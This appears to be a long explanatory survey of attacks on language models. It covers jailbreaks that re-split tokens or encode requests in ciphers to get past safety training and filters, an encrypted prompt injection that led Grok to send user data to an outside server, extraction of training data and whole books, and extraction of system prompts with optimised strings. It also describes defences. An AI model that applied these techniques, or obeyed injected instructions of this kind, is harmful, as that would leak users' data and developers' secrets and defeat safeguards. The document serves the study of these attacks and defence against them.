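### What the vocabulary gives away

A vocabulary can disclose information without anyone sending the model a message. Anyone who opens GPT-2's vocabulary file can read the Reddit usernames in it. A rare token may also show that a developer used a particular source, because a string only becomes a token if it appears often enough:

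count in the dataset + count everywhere else ≥ threshold

Suppose a string must appear 1,000 times to become a token, and a username appears 800 times on one forum and 300 times elsewhere. The username becomes a token only if the developer included the forum. A string that appears 50,000 times elsewhere becomes a token either way, so its presence in the vocabulary doesn't show whether the developer included the forum.

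Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, turned this into an attack. They trained 8 to 20 tokenisers on random halves of a collection of websites to learn which tokens are rare. They then split a website's text with the target tokeniser and calculated the share of rare tokens. An unusually high share suggests that those tokens came partly from the site's text.

The attack was tested on 4,133 websites, half of which had been used to train the target tokeniser. Given one site that had been used and one that hadn't, it ranked them correctly 75% of the time with a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 87.5% of the time with 200,000. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When limited to wrongly flagging only 1% of the unused sites, the attack identified 37% of the used ones with the larger vocabulary.

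That would be weak evidence in a dispute over training data if most of the suspected sites were not in the data. If the developer had used 100 of 10,000 sites, the attack would correctly flag about 37 and wrongly flag about 99.

Removing rare tokens from the vocabulary gives only partial protection, because the way a site's text then splits into smaller pieces can also reveal the site. After all tokens that appeared fewer than 64 times were removed, an attack adapted to this defence still ranked sites correctly 76% of the time. Stricter pruning reduced that to about 59% but removed roughly 115,000 tokens. Randomising the order of the merges barely helped.

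Jain and colleagues trained all the target tokenisers themselves and assumed that the attacker knew the training procedure and had similar data. A company may build its tokeniser from much more text, where a single website would be less likely to push a string over the threshold.

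## Why can re-split or encoded text escape a model's safety training?

A language model can often read a request in a form that its safety training never covered. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call this mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a very wide range of text, including code, misspellings and standard encodings. Safety training uses much less data and probably includes few requests in these forms. The model may therefore understand a disguised request without having learned to refuse it.

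The paper also describes a second failure, competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user can ask the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The model normally follows harmless instructions like this one, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after such an opening. GCG exploits the same conflict by targeting replies that open with agreement.

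Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests, adapted from the companies' own safety tests, and labelled the replies by hand. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered:

| Attack | Failure it exploits | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3% | 0% |
| Required agreeable opening | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on typical refusal phrases | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
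| Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters, digits and symbols | Mismatched generalisation | 34% | 38% |
| Several of these and other methods together | Both | 94% | 81% |

When the required opening was just "Hello!", GPT-4's figure fell to 6%, so the agreeable wording mattered. The explanation for Base64 is harder to check because neither company published its safety training data. Encoding a request also changes the text, which might affect a model in other ways. A cleaner test would keep every character the same and change only how the tokeniser splits them.

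### The same text in different tokens

A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps between letters, and each gap can either be a boundary between tokens or not:

possible splits = 2ⁿ⁻¹

A seven-letter word such as "penguin" can be split in up to 64 ways, if every piece is in the vocabulary. Llama 3's tokeniser always splits it into "p" and "enguin", the canonical tokenisation. The tokens "peng" and "uin" spell the same word, but the model would not normally receive them together. Unlike glitch tokens, the pieces can all be common, and only the combination is unusual.

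Models understand most of these splits. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three chat models 20 standard tests with the questions split at random or into single characters. The models kept these shares of their normal scores:

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

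The models that scored higher on normally split text also kept more of their score when the split was unusual, although three models are too few to establish a trend. An unusual split can even improve accuracy: Llama 3.1's accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were in groups of three counted from the right, as people write them. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports that tolerance of unusual splits varies between languages.

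Models probably learn to read re-split words from the word fragments in normal text. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) cites evidence that a model's early layers combine the pieces of a word into something close to the embedding the whole word would have.

Zheng and colleagues found that models with only pretraining often understood a re-split question but replied in garbled spelling, apparently imitating mistakes they detected in the input. Training on instructions and responses fixed this. A chat model can therefore answer re-split text fluently even if nobody has trained it to refuse harmful requests in that form.

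### Searching for a split that gets an answer

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, turned this into an attack that leaves the wording of a request unchanged. As with GCG, the attacker chooses an agreeable opening as the target:

best split = the split v that maximises p(opening | v)

Checking every split of a whole request would take too long, so the algorithm starts with one split, tests the splits that differ from it by a small local change, keeps the one that makes the opening most likely, and repeats. Geh and colleagues proved that a series of such changes can turn any split into any other. However, a search that only accepts the best immediate change can still miss the best split overall.

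They compared the attack with GCG and with AutoDAN, which adds text found by a genetic algorithm. A program scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it answered the harmful request, so the figures are average scores and not success rates:

| Model | No attack | GCG | AutoDAN | Re-split | AutoDAN and re-split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.275 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.170 | 0.429 | 0.150 | 0.390 |
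| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.239 | 0.214 | 0.670 |

Re-splitting worked on all three models, but it was the best single method only on Llama 3. Combining it with AutoDAN was far more effective on OLMo 2 and made little difference on Gemma 2. On Llama 3, the combination did worse than re-splitting alone, possibly because the model's training had included attacks like AutoDAN's.

The same splits also helped requests get past safety filters. Llama Guard, a filter that uses Llama 3's tokeniser, missed 3.3% of the requests in their normal form and 16.2% when they were re-split. The researchers chose the splits to work against only the chat model, so a search that targeted both the model and the filter might do better.

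Geh and colleagues argue that the problem comes from the usual order of training, in which safety training follows pretraining. Pretraining is so extensive that a word's meaning carries over to many of its splits, while safety training is a small adjustment that mostly affects the canonical split. They suggest that a full solution might require building safety into pretraining.

### What a text-only service blocks

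A text-only service would turn "peng" and "uin" back into "p" and "enguin", so most people who type into a chat window can't use this attack. The attacker needs to run a model on their own computer or use a service that accepts token numbers.

A service that accepts tokens could convert them to text and back. Geh and colleagues warn that this can lose information, because some tokenisers have several tokens for the same text. Gemma 2's tokeniser, for example, has two tokens for the letter "q".

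If a system accepts tokens as input, an attacker may not need to see probabilities or run a search. Wolf and colleagues found that random splits with 21 to 40 extra tokens made OLMo 2 7B give an unsafe reply in 22.8% of attempts. A full search produced unsafe replies for 40% of requests, and the canonical split produced none.

On a text-only service, an attacker can still change the characters, which makes the tokeniser produce different tokens. Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each harmful request and let the tokeniser split the result normally. The share of unsafe replies rose from 0% to 19.5%.

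### How re-splitting weakens a refusal

Wolf and colleagues looked inside OLMo 2 to find out why it understood a request but didn't refuse it. They trained two probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One separated harmful requests from harmless ones, a distinction closely tied to refusal, and the other sorted harmful requests into six topics. They trained both on canonical text and then applied them unchanged to re-split requests:

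| Split | Harmful requests recognised | Topics identified |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many extra tokens as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Found by the attack | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would score 35%. Random splitting weakened both the refusal signal and the topic signal. The search then weakened the refusal signal much further but left the topic as readable as before. An attacker needs this combination because a model that can't identify the topic can't give a useful answer.

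The researchers also tried restoring the signal. They calculated the average difference between the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, then added it while the model answered 80 re-split requests that had previously produced unsafe replies. The model refused 78.7% of them, and 5% still got an unsafe reply. When the researchers added a random change of the same size instead, 92.5% still got an unsafe reply. So the model's refusal mechanism still worked, but the attack had kept it from activating. This is better evidence for mismatched generalisation than the Base64 test, although it comes from one model with 7 billion parameters.

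The effect of splitting a token depends heavily on which token is split. In a separate test on the version of OLMo 2 without chat training, Wolf and colleagues split one token at a time in twenty sentences and measured the probability of a chosen continuation. The median split made the continuation about 10% less likely, but 39% of splits made it more likely, and the worst made it 56 times less likely. A developer who tests only a few random splits could easily miss the harmful ones.

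### Training a model to ignore the split

Wolf and colleagues' remedy, consistency training, teaches a model to treat every split of a prompt as it already treats the canonical one. A frozen copy of the model reads the prompt normally. The copy in training reads the same prompt with a different split, and training reduces the difference between their predictions. In the main version, the difference at each position in the reply is

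difference = sum over tokens v of p_frozen(v) × log(p_frozen(v) / p_new(v))

Suppose the frozen copy gives a 90% probability to a word that begins a refusal and 10% to one that begins an answer, while the other copy gives them 40% and 60%. The difference is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. It is zero when the two copies give the same probabilities.

The frozen copy supplies the right behaviour, so nobody has to write example answers or label prompts as harmful. The researchers sampled eight unusual splits of each prompt and trained on the two with the largest differences, along with the canonical split. They re-split only the prompt, and proved that re-splitting the reply as well would raise the lowest error the model could reach, since the model would have to predict arbitrary splits.

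After 700 training steps, they ran a new search against each trained model. These are the attack success rates and the changes in test scores, in percentage points:

| Model | Attack success before | After | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Following exact instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 40.0% | 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.0% | 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
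| Gemma 3 4B | 38.5% | 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |

The starting rates are probably too high. In an earlier round of the experiment, the researchers read 56 replies the automatic judge had labeled unsafe, and only 39 contained harmful help. But the drop is too large for these labeling errors to explain.

The losses on the two smaller models would be hard to accept in a product. A variant that matches the copies' internal activity throughout the reply protected those models equally well with smaller losses, including 13 to 14 points on IFEval. Under the main version, Llama also refused 19% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 6%.

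The training has to include harmful requests. With only harmless ones, attack success on OLMo 2 never fell below 31.5%. The protection extended to misspellings, which the training did not include. Unsafe replies stayed at or below 1% with eight random character changes. But the protection didn't reliably extend to adversarial suffixes. The success rate of BEAST, a suffix attack, fell on Llama but rose from 65.5% to 81.6% on OLMo 2 and from 46.5% to 73.5% on Gemma. One variant of the training lowered it on all three models, but also cut Gemma's maths score from 74.5% to 20.4%.

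These results weaken the case that safety must be built in during pretraining, at least for re-splitting, because a short round of extra training removed most of the problem. They also give Geh and colleagues some support, because although the model became robust to unusual splits and similar disturbances, a developer would still have to anticipate the next kind of unusual input.

### Changing the characters

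Encodings and other disguises change the text itself, so they also work where users can't submit tokens. They fall into a few broad classes:

| Class | What changes | How the model may still understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and standard encodings | A rule replaces or rewrites the letters | It learned the rule in training or from the conversation |
| Look-alike or invisible characters | The character codes, with little or no visible difference | It infers the word from its context |
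| Text drawn as pictures | Patterns of other characters form the letters | It recognises the shapes |
| Changes of spelling and case | Some letters, or which ones are capitals | It has seen many similar errors |

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, covers many alphabets, so it includes characters that look alike. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same on most screens but have different numbers, and so become different tokens. A filter for a particular word may miss it when one letter has been swapped this way, and a person checking the message won't notice the swap. Unicode also includes invisible characters, so a message can contain text that the software receives but a person can't see. Capital letters have their own numbers too, so changing case can alter the tokens, though a human reader can see the change.

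Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, suggests that ciphers, rare languages and text drawn as pictures all work for a similar reason. The task is unfamiliar enough that safety training no longer applies, but the model can still do it and has learned to be helpful. A disguise can therefore be too hard for the model to read, in which case the attacker gets nonsense.

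Simple disguises were fairly weak by themselves even in 2023. In Wei and colleagues' test, replacing letters with similar-looking digits and symbols worked on 9% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3. Leaving out the vowels worked on 16% of requests to GPT-4 and 6% to Claude v1.3.

Combined attack methods are harder to defend against than single ones. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that methods that fail individually may succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training. Wolf and colleagues' results on OLMo 2 fit this argument, since a written jailbreak prompt succeeded 12% of the time alone and 68% of the time when they also searched for a harmful split.

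### Why greater ability can make a model easier to attack

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of Base64-encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it and often answered the requests. However, popular role-play prompts worked better on GPT-3.5, so the more capable model wasn't more vulnerable to every attack.

GPT-4 struggled with a simple letter-substitution cipher, but Wei and colleagues predicted that a later model might manage it. Rivasseau found that by 2026 several newer models could learn an unfamiliar cipher from the conversation alone and sometimes used it to answer harmful requests. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 produced only gibberish when tested.

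A more capable model can also give better answers in cipher. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to Claude models answering multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. They measured how much accuracy each jailbreak cost:

share lost = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

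Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, which would take a model from 60% to about 40%. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason at length, lost an average of 7.7%. Researchers at Anthropic checked transcripts from three of the models and found that accuracy was closely related to whether the model had decoded the message. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

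These tests measure how useful a jailbroken model would be, not how often it refuses. The result for each jailbreak is the best from ten ways of asking, which is reasonable for an attacker who can practise but may overstate what one who can't would achieve. Even so, developers can no longer assume that disguising a request in a complicated way will ruin the model's answer.

### Why a filter can miss what the model reads

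Many services use a separate filter to check the messages sent to the model or the model's replies. The filter is often smaller than the model, because it has to check every message quickly and cheaply. If the model can decode a message that the filter can't, the filter has only meaningless text to check. Wei and colleagues therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

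A filter could block everything it can't read, but this would also block harmless messages containing unusual code or data. And it wouldn't catch text that seems readable but has a second meaning.

Current filters stop far more of these attacks than you might expect from this argument alone. Zhu and colleagues tested the 28 jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models that use Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers blocked most of the jailbreaks nearly every time. Some complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of requests through, but reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. An optimised string worked better than any cipher and barely reduced accuracy.

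An attacker who uses a cipher needs one that the model can decode but the filter can't. More ciphers will meet that condition if the model improves and the filter doesn't.

### Encrypted instructions in Grok and Gemini

Neither a filter nor a model can read strongly encrypted text unaided, but a model that can run code may be able to decrypt it. In *Zero-click Grok data theft* (August 2026), the security company Adversa AI reported giving Grok encrypted instructions together with the means to decrypt them. Grok decrypted them by running code in a sandbox, an isolated workspace that some chatbots have. The filter checked the encrypted text but didn't decrypt it, so it missed the instructions.

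Adversa AI demonstrated the attack on two public chatbots:

- **Grok:** the encrypted instructions were on a web page. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and messages from the conversation to an outside server, without asking for confirmation.
- **Gemini:** the researchers typed the attack into the chat themselves. Gemini produced weapon-related content that it normally withholds and, with a modified version, its system prompt. The prompt was the same in repeated attempts and matched copies that other researchers had published.

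Encryption got the instructions past a filter, but it doesn't explain why the model followed them once they were decrypted into readable text, when it could have refused. Adversa AI attributes this to the model treating the output of code it has just run as more trustworthy than a web page. If so, the Grok case is mainly an indirect prompt injection, in which encryption gets the text past the filter and the model then misidentifies the source of the instructions. Mismatched generalisation may still contribute, if safety training included few harmful instructions in the output of code.

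The demonstrations show that the attack was possible, but not how often it worked or whether it needed encryption. Adversa AI gives no success rates and acknowledges that a weaker encoding might also have passed a particular filter. The company sells a product that it says blocks such attacks. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) and SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describe the same findings without adding tests.

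Adversa AI told xAI, which makes Grok, about the problem on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. It didn't report the Gemini attack to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. Even so, the attack's success rate had fallen sharply by August, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Google had changed the filters, the model or both.

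## How do odd prompts make a model recite its training data?

In 2023, users could make ChatGPT recite some of its training data by asking it to repeat one word forever. ChatGPT would write the word several hundred times, then switch to unrelated text, a change researchers call divergence. Most of that text was nonsense, but some matched web pages word for word. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, but researchers have found other ways to extract memorised text, including nearly complete novels.

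### What counts as memorised

Memorised text exists only in the model's weights, whereas a system prompt is in its context. A passage counts as memorised if some prompt makes the model reproduce it exactly.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) counted output as memorised only if it contained a match of at least 50 tokens in a row, or roughly 38 words. To choose that length, they looked for chance overlaps between a large training dataset and news articles written after it. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that number. They also ignored repeated blank space and lists of numbers, which a model can produce without having memorised anything.

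OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers checked its output against a substitute, nine terabytes of text from four public datasets. They indexed this text with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Finding a passage then works like looking up a word in a dictionary, and takes only about 43 comparisons for nine trillion positions.

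The nine-terabyte substitute for ChatGPT's training data misses a lot of memorised text. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150, but only 70 were in the substitute.

The usual test gives a model 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the next 50. This measures *discoverable* memorisation, and the tester needs a copy of the passage. *Extractable* memorisation covers only the text an attacker can get from the model without access to the training data.

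### The repeated-word attack

Nasr and colleagues first tested models without chat training. They prompted each one with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and collected a billion tokens of output. Between 0.03% and 1.4% of the tokens belonged to memorised passages. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, produced 2.9 million different memorised 50-token sequences.

ChatGPT looked much safer. Its chat template stops a user from having it continue a piece of text, and its training makes it less likely to recite. A similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, gave a rate of only 0.02%. But a related model without the same chat training had a rate of 0.85%, which suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo had memorised more text than it recited.

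The repeated-word attack confirmed this. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, a later version of the study, also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to continue text, using 1,000 passages that the first attack had extracted:

| Model | Method | Tokens in memorised passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Wikipedia snippets | 0.02% |
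| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Wikipedia snippets | 0.85% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Repeated word | About 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | Wikipedia snippets | 16.9% |

The repeated-word attack cost $200. The 2023 version of the paper reports more than 10,000 different memorised passages, and the 2025 version puts the number at 27,171. The longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT had memorised hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences, but this estimate assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new ones at a rate similar to that of a much smaller open model.

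Nasr and colleagues checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers, addresses, names and birthdays, and found memorised ones in 16.9% of the outputs. When an output seemed to contain such details, they were real 85.8% of the time. In the later version of the paper, they counted only phone numbers and email addresses, and found them in 9.5% of 15,309 outputs.

The attack's success depended heavily on the repeated word. Repeating "company" produced memorised text more than 164 times as often as repeating "know". Some words made the model diverge less often, and others made it diverge into text that it hadn't memorised. Words of two or more tokens never worked. In GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the chance of repeating a one-token word fell from 90% to below 0.1% soon after 250 repetitions, while the chance for multi-token words stayed above 99% even after several thousand.

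### Other models and OpenAI's response

The attack worked much less well on other models. It failed on GPT-4, although fine-tuning raised the share of memorised tokens to 11.4%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the tokens it then wrote were memorised. Those tokens came from 23 documents, and the attack cost $113 in total. In a further test, all 12 open models also diverged but almost never produced memorised text. LLaMA 65B did so in less than 0.14% of cases.

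Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw in July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. They report that their repeated-word attack no longer works, but that the general problem of divergence remains. They consider the fine-tuning attack harder to fix because OpenAI would have to change the service that lets customers train its models.

Some later evidence suggests that repetition can still cause divergence. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash diverged when researchers combined the request with a technique for getting past filters. GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word. The researchers didn't try to extract training data from either model.

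### Why repetition confuses a model

In each attention layer, the weights that a token gives to earlier tokens always add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is useful. Models learn to put the spare attention on the first token, which is called an attention sink.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced how Llama 2 7B creates this sink and how repetition triggers it by mistake:

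1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Parts of this layer, called heads, mostly give attention to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens, so all its attention goes to itself, and this leaves a recognisable mark.
2. A few neurons in a later layer respond to the mark. They greatly enlarge the token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.
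3. The layers after that give the enlarged hidden state a lot of attention.
4. In a long run of one token, each copy has almost nothing except other copies to attend to. The first layer therefore marks the copies as if each were the first token, and the same neurons enlarge them.

The researchers also proved a more general result. Suppose an input has a fixed opening followed by one token repeated n times. As n grows without limit, the model's representation of the last copy approaches the one it would have if that token were the entire input. The opening gradually loses its influence because its share of the attention shrinks. If all tokens got equal attention, an opening of k tokens would receive

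share = k / (k + n)

A ten-token opening would get half the attention after ten repetitions and about 1% after 1,000. In practice, creating a false sink took from 450 repetitions in a version of LLaMA 1 to 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

This may explain why longer words didn't make ChatGPT diverge. If a word has two tokens, each one always has a different token to attend to.

Yona and colleagues tested whether the neurons in step 2 cause the enlargement by setting the neurons' output to zero, a technique called ablation. The hidden states shrank sharply for both the real first token and the repeated ones. The researchers found similar neurons in LLaMA 1, Llama 3 and Mistral, although the first attention layer didn't work the same way in every model.

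A prompt can also create false sinks without exact repetition. In Llama 2, different attention heads mark different groups of tokens, so a sequence of different tokens from the same group can have the same effect as repeating one token. This is called a cluster attack, and a filter that blocks long repetitions would miss it.

Their patch instead changes the neuron responsible for the sink. It records the neuron's activity at the second token, where there is normally no sink, and uses that value for every later token, so repeated tokens can't become sinks. On five standard tests of three models, the patch changed scores by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points.

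Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how an attention sink leads a model to recite training data. Their main example is weak, because Pythia 12B only paraphrased a web page about 3D printing, and its output would have failed the 50-token test. They also didn't measure how often the cluster attack leaks training data. Open models often diverge without leaking any, so a false sink can't be enough by itself to cause a leak.

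Nasr and colleagues suggested that repetition acts like the special token that separates documents in pretraining. Models learn to ignore what came before that token and start a new document. Yona and colleagues' results partly support this idea, since the model does treat the repeated tokens like the start of a text. It is still unclear why the model would sometimes produce a memorised document instead of a new one.

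### Searching for uncertainty

A clue comes from what happens just before a leak. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, gave Llama 2 70B 500 requests to repeat a token, and it diverged on 78% of them. When it went on to recite memorised text, it had first passed through a series of tokens where it was very uncertain what to write next. They measured this with entropy:

entropy = −(sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log₂ p(v))

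If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If 1,024 are equally likely, it is 10 bits.

They then used a modified GCG to search for short strings that keep the model's average entropy as high as possible. Ordinary GCG needs a target text, but this search doesn't, so the attacker doesn't have to know anything about the training data. The table shows the share of 500 prompts that produced a verbatim match of at least 50 tokens:

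| Prompt | LLaMA 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated token | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Twenty random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| String optimised for uncertainty | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

Random tokens reached about half the top rate on Llama 2 without any search, so a large part of the effect comes from giving the model meaningless input. The 22.2% can't be compared with ChatGPT's 3%, because it is a percentage of prompts and the ChatGPT figure is a percentage of tokens.

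These three models had no chat training. On the chat version of Llama 2 70B, the optimised strings worked 1.2% of the time, the same as random tokens. Ko and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning chat models on questions paired with the wrong answers. This raised the verbatim rate to 3.0% on Llama 2 and to 6.0% on Llama 3 70B. They also report 18.8% for Llama 3 when up to ten of the 50 tokens are allowed to differ.

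The search needs the model's weights, and the researchers left out the chat template. The results are therefore good evidence that open models still contain a lot of recoverable text, but little evidence of what someone could extract by typing into a closed chatbot.

### Getting a model to write its own training questions

A chat template can draw out post-training data. Developers usually introduce the template's special tokens during post-training, so a model learns to associate them with the examples from that stage. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the beginning of the template, up to the point where a user's message would start. The models then generated a user's question and often answered it.

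The researchers generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B, whose 939,000 fine-tuning examples are public. They turned each sample and each fine-tuning example into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the meaning of the whole text, and looked for the closest pairs. They counted a sample as memorised if its similarity to a fine-tuning example was at least 0.95 out of 1.

They found at least ten times as much memorised data by comparing meaning as by comparing wording. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic problem but changed most of the multiple-choice answers. The two versions scored 0.986 for similarity in meaning but only 0.699 for similarity in wording.

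That is a much looser test than a 50-token match, and similar text isn't always memorised. The average similarity was already 0.857 without the template's user marker, and 0.892 with it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models produced text resembling a public dataset of finance instructions even before they were fine-tuned on it. Their earlier training data may have included similar text, or such instructions may be easy to make up. A fair test therefore needs to compare the model with one that hasn't had the training in question.

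Barbero and colleagues measured how likely a model was to write its training questions before and after reinforcement learning, and found that many had become more likely. For some, the probability rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The model also reproduced some questions exactly. These results are surprising because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to write the questions.

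The extracted data can be valuable even if little of it is verbatim. Barbero and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted samples. It scored close to the version trained on the original data on most tests, although its score for following exact instructions fell from 66% to 50%. A competitor could use this method to gain some of the benefit of a developer's private dataset. But the attacker has to control the chat template, which closed services normally add themselves.

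### Whole books from commercial models

Closed models can still recite long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* describes tests on four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If that worked, they kept asking it to continue, without supplying any more of the book.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 didn't, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one succeeded. The changes included different capitalization, word order and characters.

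To measure the result, they counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, and divided their total length by the length of the book. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | $2.44 |
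| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Even the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 amounts to about 3,200 words. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it revealed more text when the researchers restarted from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals.

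Researchers extracted at least 94% of each of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including George Orwell's *1984*. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, even though they had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. As a check, they tried a novel published after the training cutoffs of the four models they tested, and none of the models could continue it.

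The researchers told the four companies about the method in September 2025, and three months later it still worked on some of the systems. All four companies' models have changed since, so these results don't show how much a current chatbot would recite.

### Are the yields too low to matter?

*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* calls the repeated-word attack prohibitively expensive, because it rarely produces training data and the results are hard to verify. The attack cost less than a cent per memorised passage on ChatGPT, but about $5 per document on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with no control over which documents came out.

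It is easy to check whether a model has memorised a particular book, because the output can be compared with a copy, but much harder to verify private information that isn't on the web. Nasr and colleagues tried to identify memorised text by comparing how predictable an output was to the model with how much ordinary compression software could shrink it. Text that is predictable to the model but hard to compress is more likely to be memorised. At the strictest setting, a manual web search confirmed more than 30% of the outputs this method selected, so an attacker would still have many false leads.

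A low yield from one method is less reassuring if an attacker can combine it with others. On GPT-Neo 6B, a small open model, Nasr and colleagues compared two ways of recovering passages from a sample of its training data. Prompting with random web snippets recovered 2,417 passages, and prompting with the passages' true openings recovered 5,010. The two methods together recovered 5,628, more than twice as many as the snippets alone.

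An attacker may also have access to several sizes of a model, or to checkpoints, the copies that a developer saves during training. Each may produce passages that the others don't. Small random changes to a model's weights can even recover text that the final version seemed to have lost. This matters most for open models, since users of a closed chatbot can vary their prompts but usually can't choose a checkpoint or change the weights.

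A single test can also miss most of what a model has memorised. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 of the longest passages that ChatGPT had already recited, removed the last 50 tokens of each and asked it to finish them. It completed 3.5% exactly. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which did not have the same chat training, completed 75%.

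## How are system prompts and the secrets in them extracted?

Unlike memorised training data, a system prompt is in the model's context. People have several reasons to try to extract it. Geiping and colleagues point out that many apps in OpenAI's GPT store are distinctive only because of their system prompts, so someone who gets the prompt can clone the app. A prompt may also list what the chatbot should refuse and when it can make exceptions, which helps anyone planning a jailbreak. Some developers also put passwords or access keys in their prompts.

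### One string for any system prompt

Geiping and colleagues used GCG to look for a string s that would make Llama-2-7b-chat repeat any system prompt. The search used each sample prompt c as its own target:

average loss(s) = average over system prompts c of −log p(c | c, s)

The prompt c appears twice because the model first reads it and then has to repeat it. To make the task harder, the researchers added an instruction never to reveal the prompt. They then tested the strings on system prompts that the search had not used.

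The best reported string made the model repeat an average of 90.4% of the system prompt per reply. Another string made the model repeat the prompt and send it to the attacker through an imaginary email tool, with a 54.7% success rate.

On a second collection of system prompts, the results depended on which characters the search could use:

| Characters allowed | Average share of the prompt repeated |
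|---|---|
| Ordinary keyboard characters | 69% and 73% (two strings) |
| Punctuation and symbols only | 80% |
| Non-Latin characters | 82% |
| Chinese characters | 63% |

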